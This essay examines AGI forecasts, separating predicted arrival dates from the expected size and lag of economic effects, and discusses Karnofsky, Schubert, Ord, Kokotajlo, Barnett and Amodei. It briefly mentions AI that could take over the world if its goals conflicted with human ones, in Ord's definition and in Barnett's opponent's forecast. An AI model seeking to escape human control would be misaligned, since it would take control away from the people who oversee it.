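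Moving from the report's 8% to Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 requires evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. His 50% by 2060 is harder to justify, because moving from the report's 13% requires evidence almost seven times as likely. The report estimates when AGI will arrive, so Ada could accept all of its figures and still expect an internet-sized effect.

Karnofsky relies on economic history to judge the size of the effect. Growth has been fairly steady for about 200 years, which he says makes him especially skeptical of dates before 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up, and one model that continues this pattern predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't put much weight on the model, which can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. The same history could also be a series of separate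 periods, each with steady growth at a faster rate than the one before. In that case another jump is possible, but we can't tell from the data when to expect it.

According to Fisher and Severini, people who expect transformation must show that machine intelligence is possible and recognizable, that history will keep following the same pattern, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. That is a fair demand of someone who calls transformation inevitable, but someone who gives it a 20% chance has to show much less. Exponential progress would also need to last only until AI could do the relevant work.

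Karnofsky's essay on AI timelines argues against waiting until experts agree. He says that no established field studies the question, and that if everyone ignored ideas without expert support, true ones could never gain it. This is a good reason to investigate the claim, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

Schubert argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (May 2026) that the burden of proof had moved to the skeptics. They could once dismiss timelines as armchair speculation. Even Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, with a median of about 2052, relied on a questionable comparison between training an AI system and the computing done by human brains. But now METR measures what AI can do, and AI companies' revenue shows what customers will pay for it. Schubert thinks very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so anyone who expects such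 a slowdown should have to explain why.

Yarrow Bouchard objected that a trend needs a cause. If you extrapolate a car's acceleration for long enough, the car exceeds the speed of light. Revenue could also come from useful but narrow products that never lead to AGI. Another commenter wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had tripled in a quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion. If it kept tripling every quarter, it would exceed world output in less than two years. The trend has to break, but we can't predict when from the revenue figures.

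The same commenter expected growth to slow, but thought Anthropic's revenue had already ruled out AI being merely the next internet or smartphone, since the leading companies in those industries earn about $1 trillion a year. That doesn't follow, because AI companies could take in well over $1 trillion a year even if AI were no bigger than the internet. By the estimate used earlier, an internet-sized AI would add roughly $9.6 trillion a year to world output.

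Schubert is right about capability. Anyone who expects AI to stop improving should now explain what will stop it. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a work week, which it reached in September 2026, to a work month by about April 2027. But US income per person has also followed a long, steady trend, growing 2% a year, and anyone who expects growth to take off should explain what will change that.

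### When the date comes first

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can also affect beliefs about how large its effects will be. Someone convinced that AGI will arrive in 2028 may conclude that its effects will be enormous before considering the economics. This is partly reasonable, because AI improving fast enough to reach human level by 2028 probably won't stop there. But AGI would need the same permits in 2028 as in 2048, and it would have fewer chips, power stations and robots to use. If AGI arrives early, its effects could therefore take longer to follow.

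Forecasters who expect AGI soon often also expect it to have large effects, because both predictions rest on the premise that AI will automate AI research. If it does, AGI should come sooner and go further beyond human abilities. A forecaster who derives both predictions from this premise can't treat one as evidence for the other.

Belief in short timelines can also help make them true. Fisher and Severini take this point from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and their spending may bring it closer. Investment is therefore weaker evidence that AGI is near, since investors may be spending only because they believed the forecasts.

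### Circular arguments

Some arguments assume the size or speed they are supposed to establish. For example, someone might argue that AI is a normal technology because it will spread slowly, and that it will spread slowly because normal technologies do. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this circular reasoning when they point to specific causes of delay, which others can check.

Fisher and Severini find a similar problem in Theodore Modis's work. An S-curve makes sense for the share of people online, which can't exceed 100%, but fitting one to the whole history of technology assumes the leveling off that Modis wants to show. They also suspect circular reasoning on the other side. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments for an approaching singularity and relied on expert surveys instead, but many of those experts may have held their views because of arguments like Kurzweil's.

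Definitions can also make the reasoning circular. If AGI means AI that transforms the economy, then "AGI will transform the economy" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any system a company might build. With this definition, a believer can explain away every disappointment by saying the system wasn't really AGI.

The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly includes impact in his definition. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecasts AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median date is 2038. This is arguably the event that matters most for planning, but his date isn't evidence that human-level AI would have these effects, because they are part of the event he forecasts. Karnofsky instead focuses on AI that can automate the work behind scientific progress, so he has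 to argue separately that it would change the world.

One way to test for a circular argument is to imagine its premise being true and its conclusion false. Matthew Barnett described such a case for AI some years before his 2025 forecast of faster growth. He expected the next ten or twenty years of AI to resemble the early decades of the commercial internet, when new companies rose to the top of the stock market but economic growth stayed sluggish. AI products would be widespread, but people would still go to work and governments would run much as before. If that is possible, popularity and high share prices can't by themselves show that AI will be bigger than the internet.

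Barnett's debate opponent expected the same kind of 2030s, but only until it was too late to stop AI from taking over. Years of popular products and ordinary growth would therefore fit both forecasts.

### The case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must be very confident that most of them are wrong. Many of them also have wide ranges, which people miss when they hear only a single year.

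He uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as an example. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves about a 10% chance for some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term:

| When it happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| The current term | 28% |
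| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo said only "four years", most people would take him to mean "between three and five". They would start complaining as soon as the four years passed, even though the forecast gave later dates a large chance.

Ord's own range is wider. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Two people could share this forecast even if one stresses that the world could change within a few years and the other that it will probably take longer. Ord wants people to plan for both possibilities. He thinks governments should prepare more for an early arrival, but that projects such as founding a research field or writing a book can still be worth starting, because there may well be time for them to have an effect.

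Ord's argument for breadth is persuasive, but averaging forecasts can hide the reason for a disagreement. Ada and Ben gave 12% and 54% to AGI by 2035 with level 9 effects soon after. Neither believes the average of 33%, which also hides their complete agreement about AGI. It is more informative to report a 60% chance of AGI and a 20% to 90% chance that level 9 effects quickly follow. Ord's reasoning also applies to size. If well-informed people disagree about whether AI will be an 8 or a 9, a forecaster should usually give both a substantial chance.

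### How to read a forecast

Before comparing one person's date with another's, it helps to find four things:

1. **Event.** What exactly has to happen, and who decides whether it has? "AGI" could mean passing a set of tests, doing most office work, or changing the economy.
2. **Size.** How large an effect does the forecaster expect, in extra output or at least on the Technological Richter Scale? If the event is a capability, the forecast may not include a size at all.
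3. **Lag.** How long after the capability do the effects arrive? If the forecaster doesn't say, the date is only a capability date.
4. **Conditions.** Does the date leave out people who answered "never", or assume that no war or government ban intervenes? A 50% chance that depends on a condition with an 80% chance guarantees only 40% overall, plus whatever chance remains if the condition fails.

Forethought quotes Dario Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI systems would be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. He also expected "profound" economic, societal and security implications, but in the quoted passage he doesn't give a figure for their size, a lag before they appear, or any conditions. Ada could accept his date and still expect the economy of 2030 to look much like today's.
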